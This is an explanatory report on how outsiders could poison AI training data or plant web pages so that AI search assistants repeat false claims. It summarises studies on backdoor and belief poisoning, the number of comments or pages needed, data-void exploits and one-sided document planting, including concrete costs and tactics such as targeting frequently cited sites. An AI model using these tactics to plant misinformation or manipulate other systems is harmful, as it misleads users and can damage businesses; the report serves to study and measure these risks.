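Even a page that passes every filter may not enter the corpus in its original words. Developers increasingly have a language model rewrite web pages, for example as encyclopedia entries or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call such rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining data. In their experiments, the share of rewrites that worked best for predicting general web text rose from under 10% in the smallest training runs to 32% in the largest. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, produced for a family of models whose largest had a 20-trillion-token data mix.

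Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives rewriting. They took pages that had passed the filters, added several kinds of poison and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. A claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, while random characters after a trigger survived in only 1.2%.

This makes sense because a faithful paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning, such as the claim that Citroën is more comfortable than Renault. A string of random characters has no meaning to keep, so a model told to write good English leaves it out or replaces it.

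Rewriting therefore weakens gibberish backdoors much more than belief poisoning. If a developer replaced every page with a rewrite, more than 20,000 gibberish documents would have to reach the rewriting stage for 250 to come out intact, compared with about 380 documents for a belief. In practice, developers usually mix rewrites with original pages, so some gibberish would still reach the training data. They also rewrite pages in other ways, such as turning them into tables or tutorials, which may preserve fewer claims than simple paraphrasing.

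### What it takes to place 250 documents

In the backdoor experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested. If each attempt to place a document in the corpus has a 0.13% chance of success, placing 250 would take about 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013).

That figure counts every page the outsider looks at, including the 96.6% that have no comments. The outsider has to post only about 6,300 comments, which is 250 / (0.719 × 0.055). One person could not easily write and post that many by hand, but software could.

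The true number is probably higher, because some pages with comments don't accept new ones from strangers. In a broader count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of comment pages let people post without an account. An outsider who used only those would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough, assuming they pass the filters at the same rate as other comment pages.

Moderation further raises the number of comments the outsider would have to post. Graf and colleagues posted comments on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the comment pages, and confirmed that a crawler could read them. But those copies had no moderators, and real sites delete a lot of spam. If only one comment in ten stayed up until a crawler arrived, the outsider would have to post 63,000. Nobody has measured what share of comments lasts that long on real sites, and the researchers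 acknowledge that protections they could not see may make their estimate too high.

A roofer who publishes on their own website avoids the moderators, but the pages must still pass extraction and filtering. If they passed as often as the comment pages did, about 4% would reach the corpus. To place 250 pages, the roofer would need to publish about 6,300, which would be unusual for a small roofing firm.

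### What it takes to shift a preference

Graf and colleagues also trained models from scratch on different amounts of belief poisoning, which earlier experiments had not done. Their five models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training data.

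They tested the models much as Zhang and colleagues had, measuring how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

In the largest model, the smallest dose raised this score from 52.5% to 63.7%, a shift of 11.2 percentage points. The researchers do not calculate how many comments that dose represents, but their figures allow a rough estimate:

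- The model trained on 1.3 billion × 40 = 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens.
- A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so the dose is roughly 10,000 comments.
- At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, that takes about 8 million attempted placements, or some 260,000 comments actually posted.

This estimate assumes that every comment goes on a different page, that moderators delete none of them, and that a comment in the middle of a web page influences a model as much as the text the researchers inserted. The last assumption is generous because, for this result, the researchers formatted that text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and few blog comments look like that.

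A larger model might not require more comments. Multiplying each dose by the size of the training set shows that the shift depended mostly on the amount of planted text, and much less on its share of the data:

| Planted tokens | Model size (parameters) | Share of training data | Shift before post-training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
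| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |

The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about eleven times as much ordinary text as the smallest one, presumably including more about Boeing and Airbus, yet similar amounts of planted text had about the same effect on both. Results for backdoors are similar, but the pattern is a little surprising for beliefs because competing text should dilute a planted claim. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. There may also be few web pages that say outright that one of these companies is better than the other, which would leave the planted text with little direct competition.

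### Most of the effect disappears in post-training

The researchers then post-trained their models on ordinary examples of chat and safe behaviour. In the largest model, the shift caused by the smallest dose fell from 11.2 points to 2.3.

Planting more text did not help. Ten times as much left a shift of 3.3 points in the same model, and a hundred times as much left a shift of 2.6 points. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

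Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues did not test why. Larger models may learn more from the same post-training examples, or they may be better at separating contexts, learning how people argue in comments without carrying those opinions into their own answers as an assistant. The format of the planted text also seems to matter, which fits the second explanation. Plain prose, the format closest to a real comment, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points at the highest dose, but none of that shift remained after post-training. With text marked as questions and answers, a shift of 2.2 points remained.

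The effect does not necessarily keep shrinking as models grow. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They planted far more text than the other study and used a different post-training recipe, so the two results are hard to compare, but together they show that model size alone does not determine whether the effect lasts. The models in both studies are also tiny by current standards.

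These results are discouraging for a small-budget actor who wants to change an assistant's opinion of a famous company. In the best available test, posting a quarter of a million comments, which is a large spam campaign, produced a change that is hard to distinguish from noise. A little-known roofer may be an easier target, but the filters would reject just as many pages, and any moderator who saw thousands of comments about one small-town roofer scattered across unrelated blogs would take them for spam.

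## How ordinary web posts get into AI search answers

Posts aimed at AI search have done better in tests than comments aimed at training data. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues posted nine articles about an engineering concept they had invented. Within a week, eight of the ten AI search systems they tested had cited at least one of the articles.

The researchers attribute this to what they call a citation–governance gap. AI systems repeatedly cite certain websites. The AI company chooses which pages to cite, but the website's owner decides who can post there. Moderators of a discussion site might remove spam or abuse from a thread about roofers, but they are unlikely to check whether a particular roofer has really lost a licence, and they don't control whether an AI system later presents the post as evidence.

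### Which websites AI systems cite

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to the ten systems and collected 17,211 citations of pages on 6,356 domains. Each system relied heavily on a few domains. Each system's 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. Baidu's own publishing site, Baijiahao, received a fifth of Wenxin's citations, while ChatGPT's most-cited domain, Wikipedia, received 3.2% of ChatGPT's.

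The systems cited the widest range of sites for news questions. The median system's top 20 domains received 30.7% of its citations for news, compared with 46.8% for product comparisons.

The systems also differed in which domains they cited most. On average, two systems' top-20 lists overlapped by the equivalent of about seven domains, and the Chinese and English-language systems drew on largely separate parts of the web. A post that one system cites may therefore never appear in another's answers.

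Three Chinese systems strongly favoured sites owned by their parent companies. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times the share that other systems gave them. ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of the citations from its assistant Doubao, and Tencent's received 14.2% of those from its assistant Yuanbao. Each company controls both its AI system and the posting rules on its sites, so it could do more to stop people from using posts to manipulate AI answers than a company that relies on other people's sites.

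### How easily a stranger can post there

Of the ten domains each system cited most, between six and ten accepted posts from the public, with an average of 8.2. Members of the public didn't necessarily write the cited pages, because a news portal may carry both its own reporting and users' posts.

The researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 15 of the sites, the barriers to opening an account and to posting were both low or medium. On 18, posts cleared review within minutes or with no visible delay.

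The remaining sites had at least one serious obstacle, such as a minimum number of followers, a slow identity check or a rule that only media partners could publish. These sites included Reddit, one of the most-cited domains. Anyone with an email address can open a Reddit account, but communities may require a record of well-received posts, and they delete a lot of material. How often AI systems cite a site is therefore a poor guide to how easily a newcomer can post there.

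### What other audits found

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, seem to depend less on the public's posts than these figures suggest. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews for trending American searches in March and April 2026. Social media, video and forum sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit supplied 14.2% of the overviews' citations, but 49.9% of the ordinary links on the first page of results. The citations were also less concentrated, with 29.7% going to the ten most-cited hosts, while the ten most common hosts among the ordinary links accounted for 54.5% of those links.

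However, half of the searches in that sample were about sports, which news sites cover heavily. Social media, video and forum sites supplied 25.9% of citations for shopping and 27.4% for cars, nearly twice their overall share, although the sample contained only a few hundred citations on these subjects. Because the sample consisted of trending searches, it probably included few on narrow topics such as roofers in a small town.

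Google's AI overviews can cite pages that rank low in its ordinary results and omit pages that rank high. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8% of the domains an overview cited were missing from the first page of results. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. Commercial health publishers appeared more often in the overviews than in those results, and government health services appeared less often.

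Two audits found that some Chinese AI search systems take an unusually large share of their citations from a single site. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English search queries into Chinese and ran them on both search engines. One host received 27.1% of the citations in Baidu's AI summaries, compared with 6.6% for the leading host in Google's Chinese summaries. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single domain received 28.6% of the citations in Doubao's app, but only about 5% on DeepSeek. Zhen and colleagues work for a company that monitors AI search, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

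Studies agree less about which source each system cites most. Liu and colleagues found that Google's AI search cited Reddit most, but Reddit received under 1% of the citations that Xu and colleagues collected, where YouTube led with 5.5%. A later study by the marketing-software company Semrush, reported by Goodwin (2026) in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, also put YouTube first in Google's overviews, but put Reddit first for ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues had found that ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most and Perplexity cited YouTube most. *Answer Bubbles*, by Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), instead found that Perplexity cited almost no social media or forums.

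Different questions probably explain much of this, since people discuss leggings on Reddit and watch match highlights on YouTube. The systems also change over time, as the figures in the title of Goodwin's article suggest. In *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, Southern (2026) reported data from the marketing company Ahrefs showing government health, research and regulatory sites climbing ChatGPT's American citation rankings. Southern also reported that most answers to logged-out free users involved no web search, so a newly planted page could not have affected those answers.

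Even the same system can give different sources for the same question. Zhen and colleagues found that the app and website versions of four Chinese assistants shared only about half of their cited domains. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that Google's AI systems and others displayed different sources when researchers repeated a request for product recommendations. If a GEO seller shows a client one favourable answer, it is therefore weak evidence that other users will get a similar one.

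### Testing the route with invented subjects

To test whether a new post could get into AI answers, Liu and colleagues chose the most-cited domain where they could post for each of the ten systems. Some systems had the same top domain, so this gave them nine publishing sites.

The researchers posted one article on each of three topics to each of nine sites, for a total of 27. Two of the topics, an engineering concept and a keyboard, were made up. The third was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. ChatGPT drafted the articles, and the researchers edited them and added traceable markers.

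*Synthetic Sources?* (Zhen et al., 2026), an audit of four AI search systems, found that about 16% of the sources they cited were AI-generated.

Before publication, none of the ten systems could give a substantive answer about either invented topic. The researchers then asked every system five questions a day about each topic, starting with general questions and ending with requests for a comparison or recommendation.

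Qwen and DeepSeek were the only systems that did not cite any articles on the invented concept. Qwen cited articles on the other two topics, so it was not excluding new posts in general. DeepSeek cited none of the 27 articles in the first week. Its citations were the least concentrated in the earlier test, which may have made its choice of sources harder to predict, but one system is too few to establish that.

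### Two citation rates from the same answers

In the first week, 176 of the systems' 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited a planted article. The researchers also report much higher rates, including 62.9% for the invented concept, but these count a system's answers on a topic only from the day it first cited one of their articles.

Both calculations use the same 176 answers with citations. The second leaves out systems that never found an article and, for the other systems, the days before they found one. That leaves 375 answers in total, so the rate across all three topics rises to 47%.

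The difference can be large. Yuanbao cited the invented concept in all five answers that counted, a rate of 100%, but its rate over the whole week was about 14%. Five answers are one day's worth, so Yuanbao must have found the articles on the last day of the week.

The full-week rate is the better estimate of what someone gets for posting an article without knowing which systems will pick it up. The rate after first citation is useful for a different purpose, because it shows how often users will encounter a page once a system has found it. For the invented concept, the counts were:

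| AI system | Answers from first citation onwards | Answers citing a planted article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Doubao | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| Wenxin | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Kimi | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Posting about the invented concept worked much better than posting about the programming debate, which plenty of other pages already covered, so the invented concept is a favourable case for the person posting.

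### A cited page may contribute nothing

Perplexity cited the planted articles in 13 answers about the invented concept but repeated none of their markers, the distinctive names and numbers that the researchers could trace. It may have taken nothing from the articles, or only the general idea.

Across all three topics, 17.5% of the first week's answers contained a citation and 7.5% contained a marker. The marker figure is more relevant to a roofer who wants AI systems to repeat that a rival lost its licence, and the citation figure to one who only wants a link to a favourable review.

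Ordinary citations also often contribute little to the answer. DeepSeek and Yuanbao mark in the text which source they are using, and Zhen and colleagues found that 39.3% of the sources these systems listed never appeared in the body of the answer. They also had a language model judge how much each of 160,860 citations on four Chinese platforms had contributed. The model rated 55.1% as nominal, meaning that the answer made little identifiable use of the page.

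Systems that cite fewer pages seem to use each of them more. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored cited pages from 0 to 1 on how often and how early an answer referred to them, how many paragraphs they supported, and how closely its wording matched theirs. ChatGPT cited an average of 6.9 pages per question, with a mean score of 0.27. Google cited 12.1 and Perplexity 16.4, both with mean scores of about 0.06. Part of the difference may be that an answer with seven sources has more room for each than one with sixteen. Still, a ChatGPT citation may be harder to get but have more influence on the answer.

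The pages an AI answer links to do not always support what it says. Xu and colleagues split Google's overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared them with the cited pages. They found that 11% lacked support because the pages did not mention the claim, contradicted it or disagreed with one another. They could not read the cited social media and video pages. If those pages supported every such claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5%.

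### Ten more invented topics

The first experiment had only two invented topics, so Liu and colleagues repeated it with ten more, including a toy, a television show, a theme park and three small shops. For each topic, they published one article on each of three sites that had worked well before. They asked all ten systems three questions about each topic every day for a week, which produced 2,100 answers.

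Nine of the ten topics were cited in at least one of their 210 answers, which was enough to count as a success. Their citation rates ranged from 22.4% to 58.1%. The tenth topic, a scented storage box, was never cited, apparently because the systems misread its name and searched for something else. With only ten topics, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

Overall, 32.4% of the answers cited a planted article. This rate covers the full week, so it should be compared with 17.5%, not 62.9%. It was higher this time, probably because every topic was invented and the researchers already knew which sites worked.

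The markers did even better, appearing in 28.8% of answers, almost as many as contained a citation. This may be because there was so little to say about these subjects. An AI system asked about a late-night soymilk stall that exists only in three articles has to use the opening hours and prices in those articles or leave the question unanswered.

The three invented shops had a combined citation rate of about 41%. They are the closest match in these experiments to a small local business, although a real business would usually have at least a few genuine pages competing with the planted ones.

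DeepSeek again cited nothing. The other systems varied by topic, and even the most successful topic reached only eight of the ten.

### One well-placed post against many others

A person with limited time can look for a better site or write more posts. Liu and colleagues compared these choices using five pairs of articles about little-visited travel destinations. The articles in each pair matched in structure, length and timing. One went on a site that AI systems had often cited in March, and the other on a site they had rarely or never cited.

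In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited site appeared in an answer first, as either a citation or a marker. The researchers then kept adding articles to the rarely cited site in each pair. The best of these sites needed 20 posts before one appeared in any AI system's answer. The worst, a blog the researchers hosted themselves, had 40 posts and received no citations within a week.

This is probably because search engines visit large publishing sites constantly but may take weeks to find a new blog. If so, the blog might eventually have received some citations, and a roofing firm's long-established website would be at less of a disadvantage. Zhen and colleagues found that brand and company websites received 12.9% of citations on the Chinese platforms, spread over 6,589 domains.

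Each of these five comparisons involved a different destination and a different pair of sites, so they do not show that one post on a popular site has as much influence as 20 posts elsewhere. In the summaries Liu and colleagues published, the article on the frequently cited site was always the more favourable one, so its tone may have helped. But tone alone seems unlikely to explain why 40 articles went unnoticed.

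A separate experiment looked at the number of posts on one frequently cited site. The researchers invented six products and published between 1 and 20 articles about each. They then put five questions about each product to the ten systems and counted the links to their articles:

| Articles posted | Citations across the ten systems |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 15 | 98 |
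| 20 | 128 |

The product with twenty times as many articles received 5.3 times as many citations. But each row describes a different product, with articles published at a different time. Some of the difference may come from a product's name or from how quickly search engines indexed its pages, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of posting more.

The table also exaggerates how many more users would see a planted page, because an answer that links to four of the articles counts as four citations. Assuming the researchers asked each question once, there were 50 answers per product, and 24 of them already cited the single article in the first row. Posting more articles could then at most have about doubled the number of answers with a planted citation.

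Individual systems did not follow the overall trend closely. Only Grok's citations rose at every step. Google's AI search cited articles only about the products with the fewest posts, and ChatGPT and Qwen cited none.

Extra posts may matter more for getting a name into the text of the answer. Zhen and colleagues found that only 8.3% of the brands mentioned in cited pages appeared in the answer. The best predictor of whether a brand appeared was how many cited sources mentioned it. This is a correlation, and well-known brands tend to appear in more sources, but it suggests that someone who wants a brand recommended may benefit from getting its name onto several pages that the system already cites.

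### When the posts come down

The systems found the original 27 articles at different speeds. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day and reached 34 citations a day by the tenth, while ChatGPT and Wenxin were slower to start citing it.

By the day after Liu and colleagues deleted the articles, the AI systems had stopped citing the ones about programming. Doubao, however, cited the ones about the invented concept on each of the test's four remaining days. Citations of the keyboard articles moved from Qwen before the deletion to Yuanbao and Doubao afterwards, so a system can apparently begin citing a page that no longer exists.

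Posts that stay online may also be cited less as they age. Among cited pages with a known publication date, Zhen and colleagues estimated that the number halved with every 39 days of age for time-sensitive questions, and every 68 days for others. This favours new posts, but a planted page may need replacing after a few months.

Four days of observation is too short to show when AI systems would stop citing a deleted page altogether. A roofer who gets a website to remove a false post about the firm may still find the post cited in AI answers several days later, and would have to check each system separately to know when it had gone.

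## Why topics with little coverage are easiest to influence

AI systems picked up the articles that Liu and colleagues planted most readily when the subject did not exist and nobody else had written about it. Real subjects can have almost as little coverage. A small-town roofer may have a website and a few reviews, but if a homeowner asks whether the firm has ever lost its licence, there may be no page that answers the question.

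Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described such data voids in a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society. They wrote about conventional search engines, where people with an agenda had learned to fill the voids before anyone else did. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same approach works on AI search, using the five kinds of void that Golebiewski and boyd identified.

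### Five kinds of data void

Some voids are brief, such as those that form when news breaks and people start searching before reporters have established what happened. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people who searched for the town's name found false posts blaming left-wing groups, which had gone online before any official account of the shooting.

Other voids come from the words people search for. Someone can coin a term, publish pages that use it and then encourage people to look it up, as happened with "crisis actors" after several mass shootings. An old term can become a void when most writers stop using it but the public keeps searching for it. When groups use different words for the same subject, their searches can also return different pages. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned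 separate sets of pages about the same scandal.

The last kind, which Golebiewski and boyd call a problematic query, is a question with a disturbing or false premise, such as "did the Holocaust happen?" Reputable writers rarely use the wording of such questions, so Holocaust deniers' pages could rank highly.

A small roofing firm fits none of these categories. Its void exists because few people have had any reason to write about it. A rival's job is easier in one respect than that of someone who coins a new term and has to persuade people to search for it, because homeowners already look up roofers by name.

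### How much of the evidence a few pages make up

If someone plants *n* pages on a question that already has *N* relevant pages, the planted share of the evidence is *n*/(*n* + *N*), as it was for training documents. Five planted pages are 100% of the evidence on a topic with no other pages, 63% for a roofer with three existing pages, 50% on a topic with five, and about 1% on a topic with 500.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of pages needed to reach a chosen share *s*:

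*n* = *sN*/(1 − *s*)

The number of pages someone must write to supply a given share of the evidence on a topic grows in direct proportion to the number that already exist. Supplying half the evidence takes as many new pages as there are existing ones, and supplying a fifth takes a quarter as many. A person who can produce 20 pages could supply half the evidence on a topic with 20 existing pages, but only 2% on a topic with 1,000.

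The formula gives every page equal weight, but AI search systems do not. A page that no search engine has indexed has no effect, even if it is the only one on the subject. The system also reads only a few of the pages that exist, so one planted page near the top of the search results matters more than fifty near the bottom. If the pages look unreliable, the system may ignore them all and reply that it has no information. The formula is a rough guide to which topics are easy to influence, but it cannot predict how often a planted page will appear in an answer.

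### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a single page on a topic with no existing coverage, an experiment he described in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The article, posted on his low-traffic personal website, claimed that competitive hot-dog eating is popular among technology journalists. It ranked the best of them, with Germain first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Some of the others on the list were real reporters who had given permission, and the rest were made up.

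Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating its claims, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may have evaluated the article more carefully or may just have been slower to find it.

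Futurism explained that the trick works when a model's training data does not cover a question and the system has to search the web. Hardly anyone had searched for or written about hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page had no competition.

Germain then wrote a second page about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the host typed the topic into Google. The AI Overview named two of the invented officers and gave details of their routines.

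Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article saying she had won a later contest, but the AI system she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain suggested that this was because other pages now supported the original story. The BBC had published Germain's own account, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false, and several blogs had written about it, so Notopoulos was writing about a topic that already had coverage.

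The same publicity probably helped correct the original claim. When Gizmodo checked later, Google's overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT at first offered a hypothetical ranking of well-known reporters. When pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's claim but said it came from a single misleading or humorous source. A false claim about a roofer is unlikely to be corrected this way, because international news organisations won't cover it.

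These tests were informal, using one or two pages and no fixed number of questions. They show that a single page can change what an AI system says, but not how often this happens.

### Fifty-six planted pages

Guerra and colleagues measured that more systematically. They drafted 90 false or invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, then discarded any that were potentially harmful, already had coverage or did not fit one of the five kinds of void, which left 56. They had ChatGPT write one web page of 700 to 1,000 words for each remaining claim, with distinctive made-up details.

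Before publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It rejected 17 and connected the other six to existing ideas, so it was not already giving the answers they later planted.

The researchers put 20 of the pages on a website more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically. They put another 21 on new websites that they submitted to Google by hand, and the last 15 on new websites that they left for search engines to discover.

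After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. That produced 56 × 3 × 3 = 504 answers. They counted a success if an answer cited the planted page, used its details without a citation or included it in a list of sources. By that measure, 156 answers (31%) were successes, and 144 of those cited the page. The success rates depended heavily on the website:

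| AI system | Established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

The zero results show that a topic's lack of coverage does not help a page that search engines have not found. Similarly, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week in an earlier test by Liu and colleagues. But submitting a new site to Google takes little effort, and pages on the submitted sites appeared in more than a quarter of the answers.

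The established site helped a great deal with Gemini but not at all with ChatGPT. The systems may rely on different search indexes, but the experiment cannot confirm this. It also cannot show which feature of the established site helped, because the site categories differed in several ways, including age, reputation and links from other pages, and each category used different topics.

### News events and conspiracy theories

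Claims attached to recent events did best, and conspiracy theories did worst. The success rates in this table come from adding up the results for the individual pages:

| Kind of void | Example of a planted claim | Success rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red | 49% | 3.57 |
| New term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" are places where sensors and tracking are switched off | 33% | 1.19 |
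| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, now protect pregnant women's emotional security | 29% | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concept | "Dual proof login shielding" is a way to log in with two checks | 27% | 0.74 |
| Problematic query | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas | 19% | 0.29 |

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Each odds ratio compares one kind of void with the average for all five, after adjusting for the website, the AI system and the other factors in the test.

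An odds ratio multiplies the odds of success, not the probability. If the average kind of void had a 30% chance of success, its odds would be 0.43. An odds ratio of 3.57 would raise those odds to 1.53, or a chance of about 60%, and a ratio of 0.29 would lower the chance to about 11%. Only the two kinds of void with these ratios clearly differed from the average.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that breaking-news pages benefited from being recent and tied to a real event, while loaded questions may have made the systems more cautious. Some of the conspiracy pages may also have competed with more existing coverage than the researchers intended. Many pages already debunk claims about 5G, for example, and the planted 5G page never appeared in an answer even though it was on the established site.

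Eight of the 41 pages on the established and submitted sites failed in all nine of their answers. The researchers estimate that differences between individual topics account for nearly 37% of the variation not explained by the six factors they measured. The outcome also changed from one day to the next for 14–18% of the voids, depending on the system.

The style of the page seemed to matter much less. In a separate analysis of ordinary web pages, ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite those with statistics, citations and accurate technical terms. In the voids, pages with these features did no better. The researchers could rule out a twofold effect on the odds, but not a smaller one. This makes sense if such features mainly help a page compete with other pages, since a page in a void has few competitors.

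### Sceptical questions and missing warnings

Users who sounded doubtful got only slightly better answers. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones. These differences could be due to chance.

Sceptical questions had a clearer effect on warnings. The researchers checked the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page for any sign of doubt, such as a remark that nobody had confirmed the claim, and found none in 109 (73%). Among the 149, warnings appeared in 41% of answers to sceptical questions and 16% of answers to neutral ones. Gemini gave warnings least often, in 18% of its answers, compared with about a third for the other two systems.

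When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the attack's success rate rose from 31% to 39%. Someone who has read a false rumour about a roofer and repeats its wording in a question may therefore be more likely to get an answer based on the rumour.

All of these questions already contained the planted term or claim. The researchers did not test broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, because they assumed that someone had already pointed the user to the little-covered topic. The 31% figure therefore applies to a homeowner who asks about a particular firm or rumour, not to one who asks for the best roofers in town.

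### What happens when other pages exist

Existing coverage may explain much of the gap between the three topics that Liu and colleagues tested first, the invented engineering concept, the invented keyboard and the debate about AI and junior programmers:

| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Citation rate from first citation onwards | Answers with a marker in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
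| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The difference between topics was probably larger over the full week. If the 1,004 answers were split about equally between the three topics, the citation rates would be roughly 39% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the debate. The concept would then have been cited about eight times as often as the debate, rather than three times.

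The keyboard was as fictional as the engineering concept, but the planted articles about it were much less effective. The questions may explain this. People who ask about an unknown concept want to know what it is, and only the planted articles could answer that. The keyboard questions were about whether it suited a particular use, how it compared with others and whether to buy it, and many pages about real keyboards cover those subjects. So even when a made-up name is a data void, a question containing it may not be. The researchers caution that they cannot attribute the gap to existing coverage alone, because the topics also differed in other ways.

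In research on Russian propaganda, Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cited Kremlin-linked websites because other sources had left gaps in coverage, not because those sites had flooded the web.

### One-sided evidence on controversial questions

Other pages on a topic make it harder to influence but don't protect it completely. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 210 controversial questions on 42 topics in public policy, technology and other areas. The researchers built a system that searched a fixed collection of documents, not the live web, and gave the five best matches to a language model, which wrote the answer.

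The researchers then added between two and seven documents per topic, all arguing for the same side. The documents were AI-written but based on real sources. Human reviewers examined 252 of the 588 documents and judged that each of these supported one side and made claims that its sources backed up.

Another model classified each answer as for, against or neutral, and the researchers averaged the results into a score. A score of +1 means that every answer was in favour, and −1 means that every answer was against. Without planted documents, the score was close to zero:

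| Documents planted per topic | Average share of the topic's documents | Score when they argued in favour | Score when they argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

A score of +0.37 means answers in favour outnumbered answers against by 37 percentage points. Four other language models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, also shifted towards the planted side, though Google's shifted much less when the documents argued against.

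The planted documents had more influence than their share of the collection would suggest, because an AI search system's answer depends on the pages it reads. At the highest level, they made up 18.9% of the documents on a topic but about 28–35% of those the model read (between 1.4 and 1.7 out of five). The search step selected them disproportionately often, perhaps because they addressed the question more directly than the existing documents did.

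Still, these topics had little coverage by web standards. Judging by the shares, a typical topic had around 30 existing documents. On a question with 3,000 relevant pages, seven more would be 0.2% of the total, lower than any share Yang and colleagues tested. They also added the documents directly to the collection, so a search engine didn't have to index them first.

Topics with little coverage are also harder to protect because the researchers' remedy depends on finding documents for both sides. They had the system choose two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, and told the model that its sources might be unbalanced. At the highest level of planting, this brought the score back to about +0.02 in both cases. But if the system finds too few documents for either side, it fills the remaining places with whatever ranks highest, which for a little-known roofer could mean more planted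 pages.

### Invented topics, obscure subjects and narrow questions

Most of these experiments used invented topics because planted claims about them are easy to trace and harm no one. But people worried about manipulation are usually worried about real subjects. Some are obscure, like the roofer. Others are well known but have details nobody has written about, such as whether one branch of a national hotel chain has bedbugs.

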